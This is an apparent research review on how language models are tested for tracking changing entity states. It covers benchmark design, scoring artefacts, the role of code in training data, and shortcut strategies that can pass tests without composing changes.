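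The longest series in recent tests are difficult even for the strongest models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it describes as reasoning models. They had to produce the final values themselves:

| Kind of update | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | strong |
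| Replace a value | x = 2 | strong |
| Change a value by a given amount | x = x + 5 | falls to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Swap two values | x, y = y, x | falls to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The theory predicts a difference between the last two rows but not between the second and third. Additions give the same total in any order, and the paper proves that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle any number of updates like those in the third row. If the models wrote out every step, the theory wouldn't rule out success on swaps either.

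A simpler explanation is that small errors accumulate. If a model gets each update right 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right. One mistake in a series of additions or swaps usually makes the final answer wrong. When updates replace values, mistakes made before a variable's last update don't affect its final value. The accuracy scores can't confirm this explanation, because they don't show whether the models worked through every update or skipped some.

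The paper's own analysis suggests something similar. It counts the steps at which changing a variable could affect the final result, and finds that series with many such steps are harder for the models trained directly on StateBench. Many short Python functions in CruxEval, a test of code understanding, also have many such steps. How often they occur in other kinds of text is still unknown.

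## Is code in the training data necessary?

Showing that code isn't necessary requires a model that tracks entities after training on text without code. Pythia, OLMo 2 and Llama 2 don't qualify, because all three were trained on some code. The closest candidates come from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly as many words as a person hears while learning to speak.

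### A hundred million words without code

The 2025 challenge allowed 100 million words in its main track and 10 million in a smaller one. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list the sources of the standard corpus for the main track:

| Source | Words |
|---|---|
| Speech addressed to children | 29 million |
| Children's stories | 26 million |
| Film subtitles | 20 million |
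| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 million |
| Conversations from the British National Corpus | 8 million |
| Conversations from the Switchboard corpus | 1 million |

Entrants could bring their own texts, but the organisers trained their baseline models on the standard corpora.

The organisers turned the boxes test into a multiple-choice task, so that a model doesn't have to write an answer or learn the format from examples. Each item has five possible continuations, so guessing scores 20%. The model passes an item if it gives the right continuation the highest probability.

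Suppose Box 1 holds a key and Box 2 holds a map. Someone puts a coin into Box 1, takes the key out, and then puts a ring into Box 5. The right continuation for Box 1 is "the coin". The organisers made some wrong continuations by copying the box's earlier contents ("the key"), the contents of a neighbouring box ("the map") or the result of the latest operation ("the ring"). They made others by randomly swapping, adding or removing objects, which could give "the coin and the hat". A model that only repeats the opening description should fail whenever a box's contents have changed.

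### Scores that an untrained model can match

Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, compare entity-tracking scores for some of the challenge's strongest models and for their own RecursiveGPT, which runs the same layer many times:

| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (baseline, scored on next-token prediction) | 34.6% | 30.9% |
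| AMLM (a winner in the 10-million-word track) | 44.2% | not entered in the comparison |
| RecursiveGPT (28 million and 124 million parameters) | 24.5% | 34.4% |
| RecursiveGPT-Large (404 million parameters) | not trained | 32.7% |

All these scores are above 20%, but that is weak evidence of tracking. If a quarter of the items involve no operation on the queried box, as in the original test, a model that gets those right and guesses the rest will score

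0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 20% = 40%.

Only AMLM did better. GPT-BERT also scored lower after training on ten times as much text. Gülbahar and colleagues call this counterintuitive and treat the benchmark with caution.

A more serious problem is that AMLM's score of 44.2% is barely higher than that of similar models with no training. AMLM is a *masked* model, which learns to fill gaps using the words on both sides. Bylinina (2026), in *Augustinian BabyLM*, found that masked models score about 42% on this task before training, when their parameters are still random.

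Bylinina attributes the high starting score to the length and frequency of the possible answers. To see how length can matter, consider an untrained model that gives each of V tokens the same probability. Its score for an answer with k tokens is

log p = −k log V,

so it always picks the shortest answer. If the right answer is the shortest more than a fifth of the time, the model beats chance without having learned a word of English.

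The scores of Bylinina's models fell during training. At every checkpoint, they did worst on boxes with no operations and best on boxes with five, whereas a model that tracked entities should show the opposite pattern. Initialising some words with information from images only delayed the fall, though it had first looked like a 17-point gain. Bylinina concludes that entity-tracking scores from masked models are an artefact of the scoring.

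Bylinina didn't test next-token models, so the finding doesn't directly discredit GPT-BERT's 34.6%, but adding up log-probabilities can favour short answers in those models too. Charpentier and colleagues also report that entity-tracking scores in the main track tended to start high, drop and then rise again during training, while grammar scores rose. The initial drop could be the same artefact fading, and the later rise could be real learning. Scores split by number of operations would help distinguish the artefact from learning.

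In *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*, Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025) report another fault in the challenge's evaluation software. A system that gives both sentences of a pair identical scores can get full marks. They found this with pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and it may not affect the boxes task.

Even if a BabyLM model clearly failed this task, that would be little evidence about whether code is necessary. The main corpus has about 130 million tokens, and Pythia was trained on roughly 2,300 times as many. The simplest explanation for the failure would be that the BabyLM model was trained on very little text.

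### Simplified text and entity tracking

The kind of prose may matter as well as the amount. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, took 2 billion tokens of educational web pages and had Llama 3.1 rewrite them, paragraph by paragraph, in shorter sentences and simpler words. They trained next-token models of six sizes on each version and tested them on the same five-way boxes task:

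| Parameters | Original text | Simplified text |
|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 16.2% | 18.8% |
| 58 million | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| 79 million | 28.9% | 20.7% |
| 124 million | 25.1% | 21.8% |
| 256 million | 29.7% | 22.6% |
| 500 million | 20.8% | 22.1% |

At the four middle sizes, models trained on the original text scored 3 to 8 points higher. Velasco and Roque conclude that more complex text helps entity tracking. The largest model was an exception and scored close to chance with either version. They suspect that 2 billion tokens were too few for a model of that size.

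The rewriting may also have removed some of the information a model needs to learn tracking. In one of the paper's examples, the original text describes the writer as "sitting in my office", and the simplified version omits the office. Later sentences can depend on this kind of state, such as a person's location. If the rewriting often dropped such details, the advantage of the original text may come from its content rather than its difficulty.

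Both sets of models also trained on separate paragraphs of at most 512 tokens, so their training included no changes that unfold over longer text. Each entry in the table comes from one training run, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the study makes it plausible that some prose teaches tracking better than other prose, so an experiment on the effect of code would have to use the same prose for all its models.

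### What controlled mixtures of code and prose have measured

Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, did keep the prose the same. They trained models with 374 million parameters from scratch on mixtures of web text and code from GitHub, with five random seeds for each mixture. They varied the share of code, m, in two ways:

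- **Competitive.** The total stays at 132 billion tokens, so every token of code replaces a token of prose. The share of code goes from 0 to 90%.
- **Additive.** The prose stays at 132 billion tokens and the code comes on top, which makes the total 132/(1 − m) billion. At 50% code, the total is 264 billion.

For each additive mixture, they also trained a prose-only model on the same total number of tokens. The 2024 matched pairs lacked this control.

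Code helped with some tasks and hurt with others. After fine-tuning, models with more code in their training were better at translating sentences into logical formulas. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula has to state that the hedgehog did the eating and that the cake was eaten. Petty and colleagues found that the models had become better at putting the right participants in the right roles, with little or no improvement in the form of the output, such as balanced brackets.

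Code also improved multi-digit arithmetic, although in the competitive setting the benefit peaked at 40 to 50% code. Code made models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, working out what a speaker implies, and general knowledge.

None of the results that Petty and colleagues discuss is for entity tracking. This includes those from *To Code, or Not To Code?*, a study from the same year by Aryabumi and colleagues that held the amount of data fixed and used models of up to about 2.8 billion parameters. According to Petty and colleagues, that study examined reasoning and natural-language tasks and found that world knowledge declined as the share of code rose. The best-controlled evidence on code therefore doesn't yet show whether entity tracking requires it.

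The clearest gains from code came on tasks with formal output, while performance got worse on the passive task, where both input and output are ordinary English. If entity tracking follows the same pattern, code should help more with numbered boxes than with stories, as Drożdż and Heilbron suspect. But assigning participants to roles is closely related to binding, so code might help with stories too.

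### How many bindings a model can hold

A model that mixes up the boxes will fail even if it follows the operations correctly. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measures how many entity-task pairs a model can keep apart. Each text assigns a one-word task to each of K entities, and some texts also include irrelevant filler. The assignments never change, and the model must then give the task of one entity.

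They define capacity as the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its level with one pair to the level of guessing. They measured it with two instruments. One tested 30 open models of up to 12 billion parameters and recorded the smallest number of pairs, from a fixed list, at which recall was below the halfway point. On this measure, the Pythia series is almost flat:

| Pythia model | Capacity |
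|---|---|
| 410 million | 3 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 6 |
| 6.9 billion | 4 |
| 12 billion | 4 |

Models with pre-2023 training recipes had a median capacity of 3, and more recent ones had a median of 16. The groups overlap a good deal. OPT-6.7B, an older model, reached the test's maximum of 24, while the newer OLMoE reached only 6. But the difference in medians held up when Ravulapalli and Chadha accounted for the tendency of models from the same family to be alike.

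The other instrument fitted a smooth curve to each model's recall, which locates the halfway point more precisely. It covered twelve models of at most 3 billion parameters, and the fitted capacity grew with the number of parameters N:

K₅₀ = c · N^0.82.

In a fit to eleven models, the training recipe made no detectable difference after accounting for model size. This result is weak because only three of the models were recent.

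The two measures also give different results for individual models. OPT-1.3B had a capacity of 10 on the coarse measure and 38.1 on the smooth one. The GPT-2 models had a capacity of 3 on one measure and failed with even a single pair on the other. The formula predicts that capacity increases almost fivefold from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but Pythia's capacity on the coarse measure only doubled. It is therefore unclear how much capacity depends on size and how much on training.

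"Recipe" covers everything that changed in about 2023, including the amount, quality and sources of the text, so comparing the medians of 3 and 16 doesn't isolate the effect of code. Pythia's training data included some code and its measured capacity was still low, so including some code isn't enough by itself to produce a high capacity. Ravulapalli and Chadha call for controlled training comparisons to find out whether better binding improves tracking.

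Low capacity could help explain why small models do better on stories than on boxes. The standard boxes test begins with seven boxes and about fourteen objects, while Drożdż and Heilbron's stories have at most four objects. If a Pythia model loses half its recall at around four pairs, it will confuse the boxes' contents before any object is moved. But capacity can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia's scores on the stories kept rising up to 12 billion parameters while its capacity on the coarse measure hardly changed.

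Tuning after pre-training didn't raise capacity in the one series that Ravulapalli and Chadha tested at every stage, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. Its capacity was 16 as a base model and after each of three kinds of tuning. If this holds for other model families, alignment tuning probably improved results on the boxes test in some way other than by increasing the capacity for bindings.

### An experiment that could decide the question

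Petty and colleagues provide most of the design. At each of several sizes, researchers would train three models from scratch:

- A, on 132 billion tokens of prose
- B, on the same prose and 132 billion tokens of code
- C, on 264 billion tokens of prose

Comparing B with C shows whether code helps more than the same amount of extra prose, and comparing A with C shows the effect of the extra prose alone. The prose would need more cleaning than usual, because Petty and colleagues expect some code to remain even in web text filtered to exclude it. Otherwise, a few programming tutorials could leave it unclear whether A and C had learned without code.

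The main practical difficulty is model size. In the 2024 study, two base models with 7 billion parameters scored below the random baseline on non-trivial boxes, so models the size of Petty and colleagues', with 374 million parameters, would probably all fail with or without code. The experiment would have to include larger models. Training one with 13 billion parameters takes about 35 times as much computation as training one of Petty and colleagues' models on the same number of tokens, and each condition needs several random seeds.

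All the models should take both the boxes test and a set of stories. The boxes results need to be split by the number of operations on the queried box, with enough items at each number. With n items, the standard error of an accuracy p is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

which is at most 2 percentage points for 625 items. Since a program writes the items, large numbers of them cost little. Drożdż and Heilbron used 550 trials in each format, which would be nearly enough for an overall comparison but not for a separate one at each level of complexity.

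Bylinina also recommends running every multiple-choice test on the untrained model first, which takes little compute. If that model scores well above chance, the answer options need fixing before the test is used to compare training data. Researchers should also give the trained models worked examples and the same instruction tuning, in case training on prose teaches entity tracking but the ability doesn't show up in tests without this help.

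The possible results would favour different views:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| A and C stay at the baseline on changed boxes at every size, and B rises above it | Kim and Schuster's view that prose alone is not enough |
| C tracks changes too, but only at a larger size than B | Code makes learning more efficient but isn't necessary |
| B leads on boxes, and B and C are equal on stories | Drożdż and Heilbron's view that the boxes test favours models that know code |
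| B leads on untouched boxes and by no more on changed ones | Code helps with binding or the format, not with tracking |
| A and C fail at first but match B after tuning | Prose teaches the ability, and the base model doesn't show it |

Researchers could learn little from the scores about whether models keep a running state or look up the answer. To find out, they would have to examine the activations of B and C as Tang and colleagues did. Testing the limits of the architecture would also require varying the number of layers and using much longer series of changes.

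A single model that tracks entities after training only on prose would prove that code is unnecessary. If C fails, that would not prove code is necessary, because a larger model or more prose might still succeed. Any evidence that code is necessary would then have to come from how the scores change with model size. That evidence would be strong if B improved steadily while C stayed flat, but weak if C also improved, starting at a larger size.

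## Which tests can be passed without tracking changes?

The other dispute is about what the tests measure. A good score is evidence of tracking only if a model couldn't get it with a simpler strategy, so it helps to look for the simplest strategy that passes each test.

For the standard boxes test, that strategy is probably the *last-mention rule*, which places each object in the box it ends up in according to the last sentence that mentions it. If that sentence removes the object, the rule places it in no box.

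### Three boxes and two strategies

Suppose Box 0 contains the apple, Box 1 contains the book and the pin, and Box 2 contains the bell. Three operations follow:

1. Move the pin from Box 1 to Box 2.
2. Move the bell and the pin from Box 2 to Box 0.
3. Remove the apple from Box 0.

| Box | Right answer | Repeating the opening description | Last-mention rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bell, pin | apple (wrong) | bell, pin (right) |
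| 1 | book | book, pin (wrong) | book (right) |
| 2 | empty | bell (wrong) | empty (right) |

The pin moves twice, but step 2 gives its final box, so the last-mention rule can find the pin without using the first move or tracking what the boxes held in between.

If step 2 is reworded as "Move the contents of Box 2 to Box 0", the right answers stay the same. But the pin is now last named in step 1 and the bell in the opening description, and both sentences put the object in Box 2. Applying the rule therefore gives an empty Box 0 and a Box 2 that holds the bell and the pin, so only the answer for Box 1 is right.

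On the standard test, the rule gives the right answer for every box, however long the text. No two objects share a name, and an object moves only when a sentence names both the object and its new box, so the last such sentence gives the object's final location.

A model that followed the rule on these texts would track entities in the sense that it would give their correct states after the operations. But it would never compose changes, that is, use the result of one change to work out the effect of the next. A perfect score on the standard test is therefore not evidence that a model can compose changes.

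### Unnamed contents, ambiguous names and swaps

The rule works only when a sentence names both the object and its new place. It fails on "Swap the contents of Box 1 and Box 2", which names no objects, and on "swap the pin and the bell", which names no places. In AmbiRef, "the guitar" could mean either of two guitars, so a reader has to know which one was in the box.

Even so, the rule can give the correct answer for many items in these variants. In Kim and Schuster's printed MoveContents example, it gives the correct answer for five of the seven boxes, including two of the four that an operation affected. Researchers would therefore have to split the scores by number of operations and also separate out the boxes affected by a move that doesn't name its objects.

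The last-mention rule still gives the right answer for some chains in which objects are moved without being named. *Chain and Causal Attention for Efficient Entity Tracking* (Fagnou, Caillon et al., 2024) illustrates the task with an apple in Box A and an empty Box B. The contents of A go into B, a book goes into A, and the contents of B go into A. Box A ends up with the apple and the book, as the rule predicts, because the apple has returned to where it started.

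Fagnou and colleagues call the standard test "too easy" because most of its sentences name the objects. They trained small transformers on two versions of it, one close to the original and one in which no move names its objects. They also tried a modified attention layer that can follow a chain of references in a single step. If the matrix A holds the attention weights, A² leads two references back and A³ three, and the new layer combines them all in proportion to

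A + γA² + γ²A³ + …,

with γ = 0.9. The table shows how often each model gave the contents of all the boxes correctly:

| Model | Mostly named objects | Unnamed moves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 2 layers | 45.1% | 58.8% |
| Ordinary attention, 5 layers | 84.6% | 97.0% |
| One ordinary and one modified layer | 70.6% | 99.1% |

Every model scored higher on the version that should be harder, but that version also had shorter texts, with 1 to 31 operations instead of 32, and half its boxes started empty. Comparing models on the same version is more informative. The ability to follow chains let two layers outperform five only when the moves were unnamed, which suggests that this version does require more composition. The evidence is modest because results on the first version varied a lot between runs.

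### Do models follow the rule?

A model could pass the standard test with the last-mention rule, but that doesn't show that any model uses it. A few earlier results are at least compatible with models using the rule. When Kim and Schuster fine-tuned T5 on the harder variants, it made almost all its mistakes on items with an operation that depended on a box's current contents. On StateBench, two 7-billion-parameter models did well when each update stated a variable's new value but performed at chance when some updates were swaps.

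The removal failures that Tang and colleagues found allow a more specific check of the rule. It should fail when someone removes a hat from the wrong box, or removes one of two pills, because the last mention of "hat" or "pill" is a removal. It should succeed when someone puts a removed peach back. Llama-3.1-70B failed more often in the first two situations than in the third, but a model that strictly followed the rule would always have failed in the first two. CodeLlama-13B also failed in most of the texts where the peach was put back, so the rule describes that model's behavior poorly.

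### The stories about tidying a room

Drożdż and Heilbron print one question for each of their 11 combinations of complexity level and queried object. The last-mention rule, applied by hand, gives the correct answer to all 11. In three of them, the object never leaves the container where the character first puts it, so binding is enough to answer correctly.

The rule still requires some understanding of language. In "She picked up the key and put it into the modern box", the reader has to connect "it" with the key. But no question requires combining two moves. A sentence such as "She emptied the basket into the box" would make that necessary and still sound like part of a story.

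Drożdż and Heilbron checked for an effect of recency by varying which object they asked about. This check would detect a tendency to favour whatever came last, but not a strategy of finding the last sentence about the queried object, wherever that sentence appears.

An even cruder rule is to name the last container in the story, whatever the question. It gets 6 of the 11 printed questions right, or 54.5%:

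| Level | Questions | Right with the last container named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The smallest instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model scored almost the same in this format, at 55.3%. The match may be a coincidence. Scores for each queried object would help show whether it is, since a model using this rule should nearly always be right about the last object at level 5 and wrong about the other three.

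### When the format hides an ability

A test can also be too hard for reasons that have nothing to do with tracking. Developmental psychologists call such difficulties *task demands*. For example, a child may know the answer but not understand the question. Hu and Frank applied the idea to 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using two comparisons:

- **Writing an answer or choosing one.** The tasks were number puzzles and trick questions, such as how much a coat costs if it and a chair cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more.
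- **Answering a question about language or having probabilities read off.** For example, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it gave a higher probability.

For tasks scored by accuracy, they measured the gap between the easier and the harder format as a difference in log odds:

gap = log[p_easy / (1 − p_easy)] − log[p_hard / (1 − p_hard)].

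The gap tended to shrink as models grew, and this trend was statistically significant for every task except the trick questions. OLMo 7B also showed its abilities earlier in training when tested in the easier format. Hu and Frank conclude that demanding formats can hide what smaller and less-trained models can do.

Guessing complicates the comparison between writing an answer and choosing one. Suppose a model knows 10% of the answers. If it gets the rest wrong when writing and guesses between two options when choosing, it will score 10% and 55%, a gap of 2.4 in log-odds. If it knows 80%, it will score 80% and 90%, a gap of only 0.8. The gap shrinks as the model knows more, even though neither format hides what it knows. In the grammar task, guessing gives 50% in both formats, so that task is better evidence that small models have hidden abilities.

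None of Hu and Frank's tasks involved entity tracking, and their smallest model had a billion parameters. Pythia, the family behind the claim about 410 million parameters, was also an exception, because its performance gap between writing an answer and choosing one hardly changed with size. Their study is therefore better evidence for the general principle than for any claim about small Pythia models.

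The stories themselves provide more direct evidence. The smallest OLMo 2 base model scored 88.5% on the continuations, but base models did no better than chance when they had to write the answer, a difference too large for guessing to explain.

After instruction tuning, the same model scored 78.0% on the continuations, the score expected if it could answer 56% of the items and guessed on the rest. That 56% is almost the same as its written score, so there is little sign that the written format still understated the model's ability by much.

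### Asking for a place or for contents

It also matters whether the question is about an object or a container. In the example with three boxes, completing "The pin is in" requires locating one object, while completing "Box 0 contains" requires finding the bell and the pin and excluding the apple.

Suppose a model places each object correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are independent. It will answer 90% of questions about the pin correctly, but its chance of getting all three objects right for Box 0 is 0.9³, or 73%, and with six objects the chance falls to 53%. Because the boxes test asks for contents and gives no credit for partial answers, it can produce much lower scores than the stories even if the model's ability is the same.

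Questions about an object's location also leave some errors undetected. A model may correctly answer that the key is in the box but fail to answer that the drawer is now empty, and none of the printed story questions is about an empty container.

### When comparing continuations makes a test too easy

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a right and a wrong continuation reduces task demands, but the model can also score well because of preferences unrelated to the entities' state. The choice of wrong continuation therefore matters as much as the choice of right one.

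Drożdż and Heilbron print 11 pairs of continuations. In nine of them, the wrong continuation has the character take the object from a container it was never in. In three of these, the story hasn't mentioned that container. The other two pairs use the object's previous container, which is the obvious mistake for a reader who missed the move.

A model that remembers which containers an object has been in but not their order would get the nine pairs right and guess on the other two, for an expected score of 10/11, or 91%. The largest Pythia model scored 89.6%. This strategy can't be the whole explanation, at least if the printed pairs are typical, because it should work perfectly at levels 4 and 5, and Drożdż and Heilbron found that accuracy fell as complexity increased.

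The level-2 example, one of the two harder pairs, contains another cue. The right continuation ends with the wallet going into the bag, which the story has mentioned, and the wrong one ends with it going into a basket, which is new. A model biased towards words already in the story could pass this example for that reason alone.

A fixed preference for a particular container is less of a problem because the researchers chose the containers at random, so a model that always favours "box" should gain about as often as it loses. BabyLM's five-way version of the boxes test is more vulnerable to such preferences because its answers differ in length, and untrained masked models score far above chance on it.

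Hu and Frank averaged the log-probability over each answer's tokens to correct for differences in answer length on the trick questions. If an untrained model gives every token the same probability, averaging removes the advantage of short answers, but not a preference for common words.

Bylinina uses a more general solution, which is to score mirror-image items together, so that a noun that is the right answer in one item is the wrong answer in the other. The test measured knowledge about objects with sentences such as "A cucumber is green" and "A dune is green". Some models had received information from images about certain nouns. In one training run, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when such a noun was the right answer and lowered it by about as much when it was the wrong one. Scoring the paired items together cancelled the effect.

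The same method would work for stories. In one version, Emma moves the wallet from the bag to the box, and in the other, from the box to the bag. Both versions have the same two continuations, but the right answer in one is the wrong answer in the other. A model would get credit only for getting both versions right, so it couldn't pass by always favouring "box" or by remembering the containers without their order. It could still pass by choosing the last container mentioned.

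Hu and Frank cite a study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing them. They suggest this may be because the study's wrong options were designed to be tempting.

### What each test demands

The table applies the two strategies to the main tests. For the stories, "repeating" means naming the first container that held the object.

| Test | What a right answer demands | Repeating the opening state | Last-mention rule |
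|---|---|---|---|
| Alchemy beakers | Working out amounts and colours after pouring and mixing | Right for 62.7% of beaker states | Also right for many emptied beakers, but not for most mixtures |
| Standard boxes test, AltForms | Finding the latest place of every object linked to the box | Passes only if the contents are the same as at the start | Passes |
| BabyLM's five-way version | Recognising the right contents among five options | Passes only if the contents are the same as at the start | Passes |
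| MoveContents | Knowing what a box held when someone moved its contents | Passes only if the contents are the same as at the start | Usually fails on boxes affected by an unnamed move |
| AmbiRef | Knowing which of several similar objects was in a box | Passes only if the contents are the same as at the start | Fails where the missing adjective matters |
| Removing one of two pills | Knowing which pill the removal affects | Passes, because the queried box hasn't changed | Fails |
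| Stories, one-word answer | Finding the latest place of one object | Passes 3 of 11 printed questions | Passes all 11 |
| Stories, two continuations | Telling the latest place from one other place | Passes 3 of 11 printed pairs and has to guess on 6 | Passes all 11 |
| Long series of swaps | Applying each swap to the result of the earlier ones | Passes only if the queried item ends where it began | Passes only if the queried item ends where it began |
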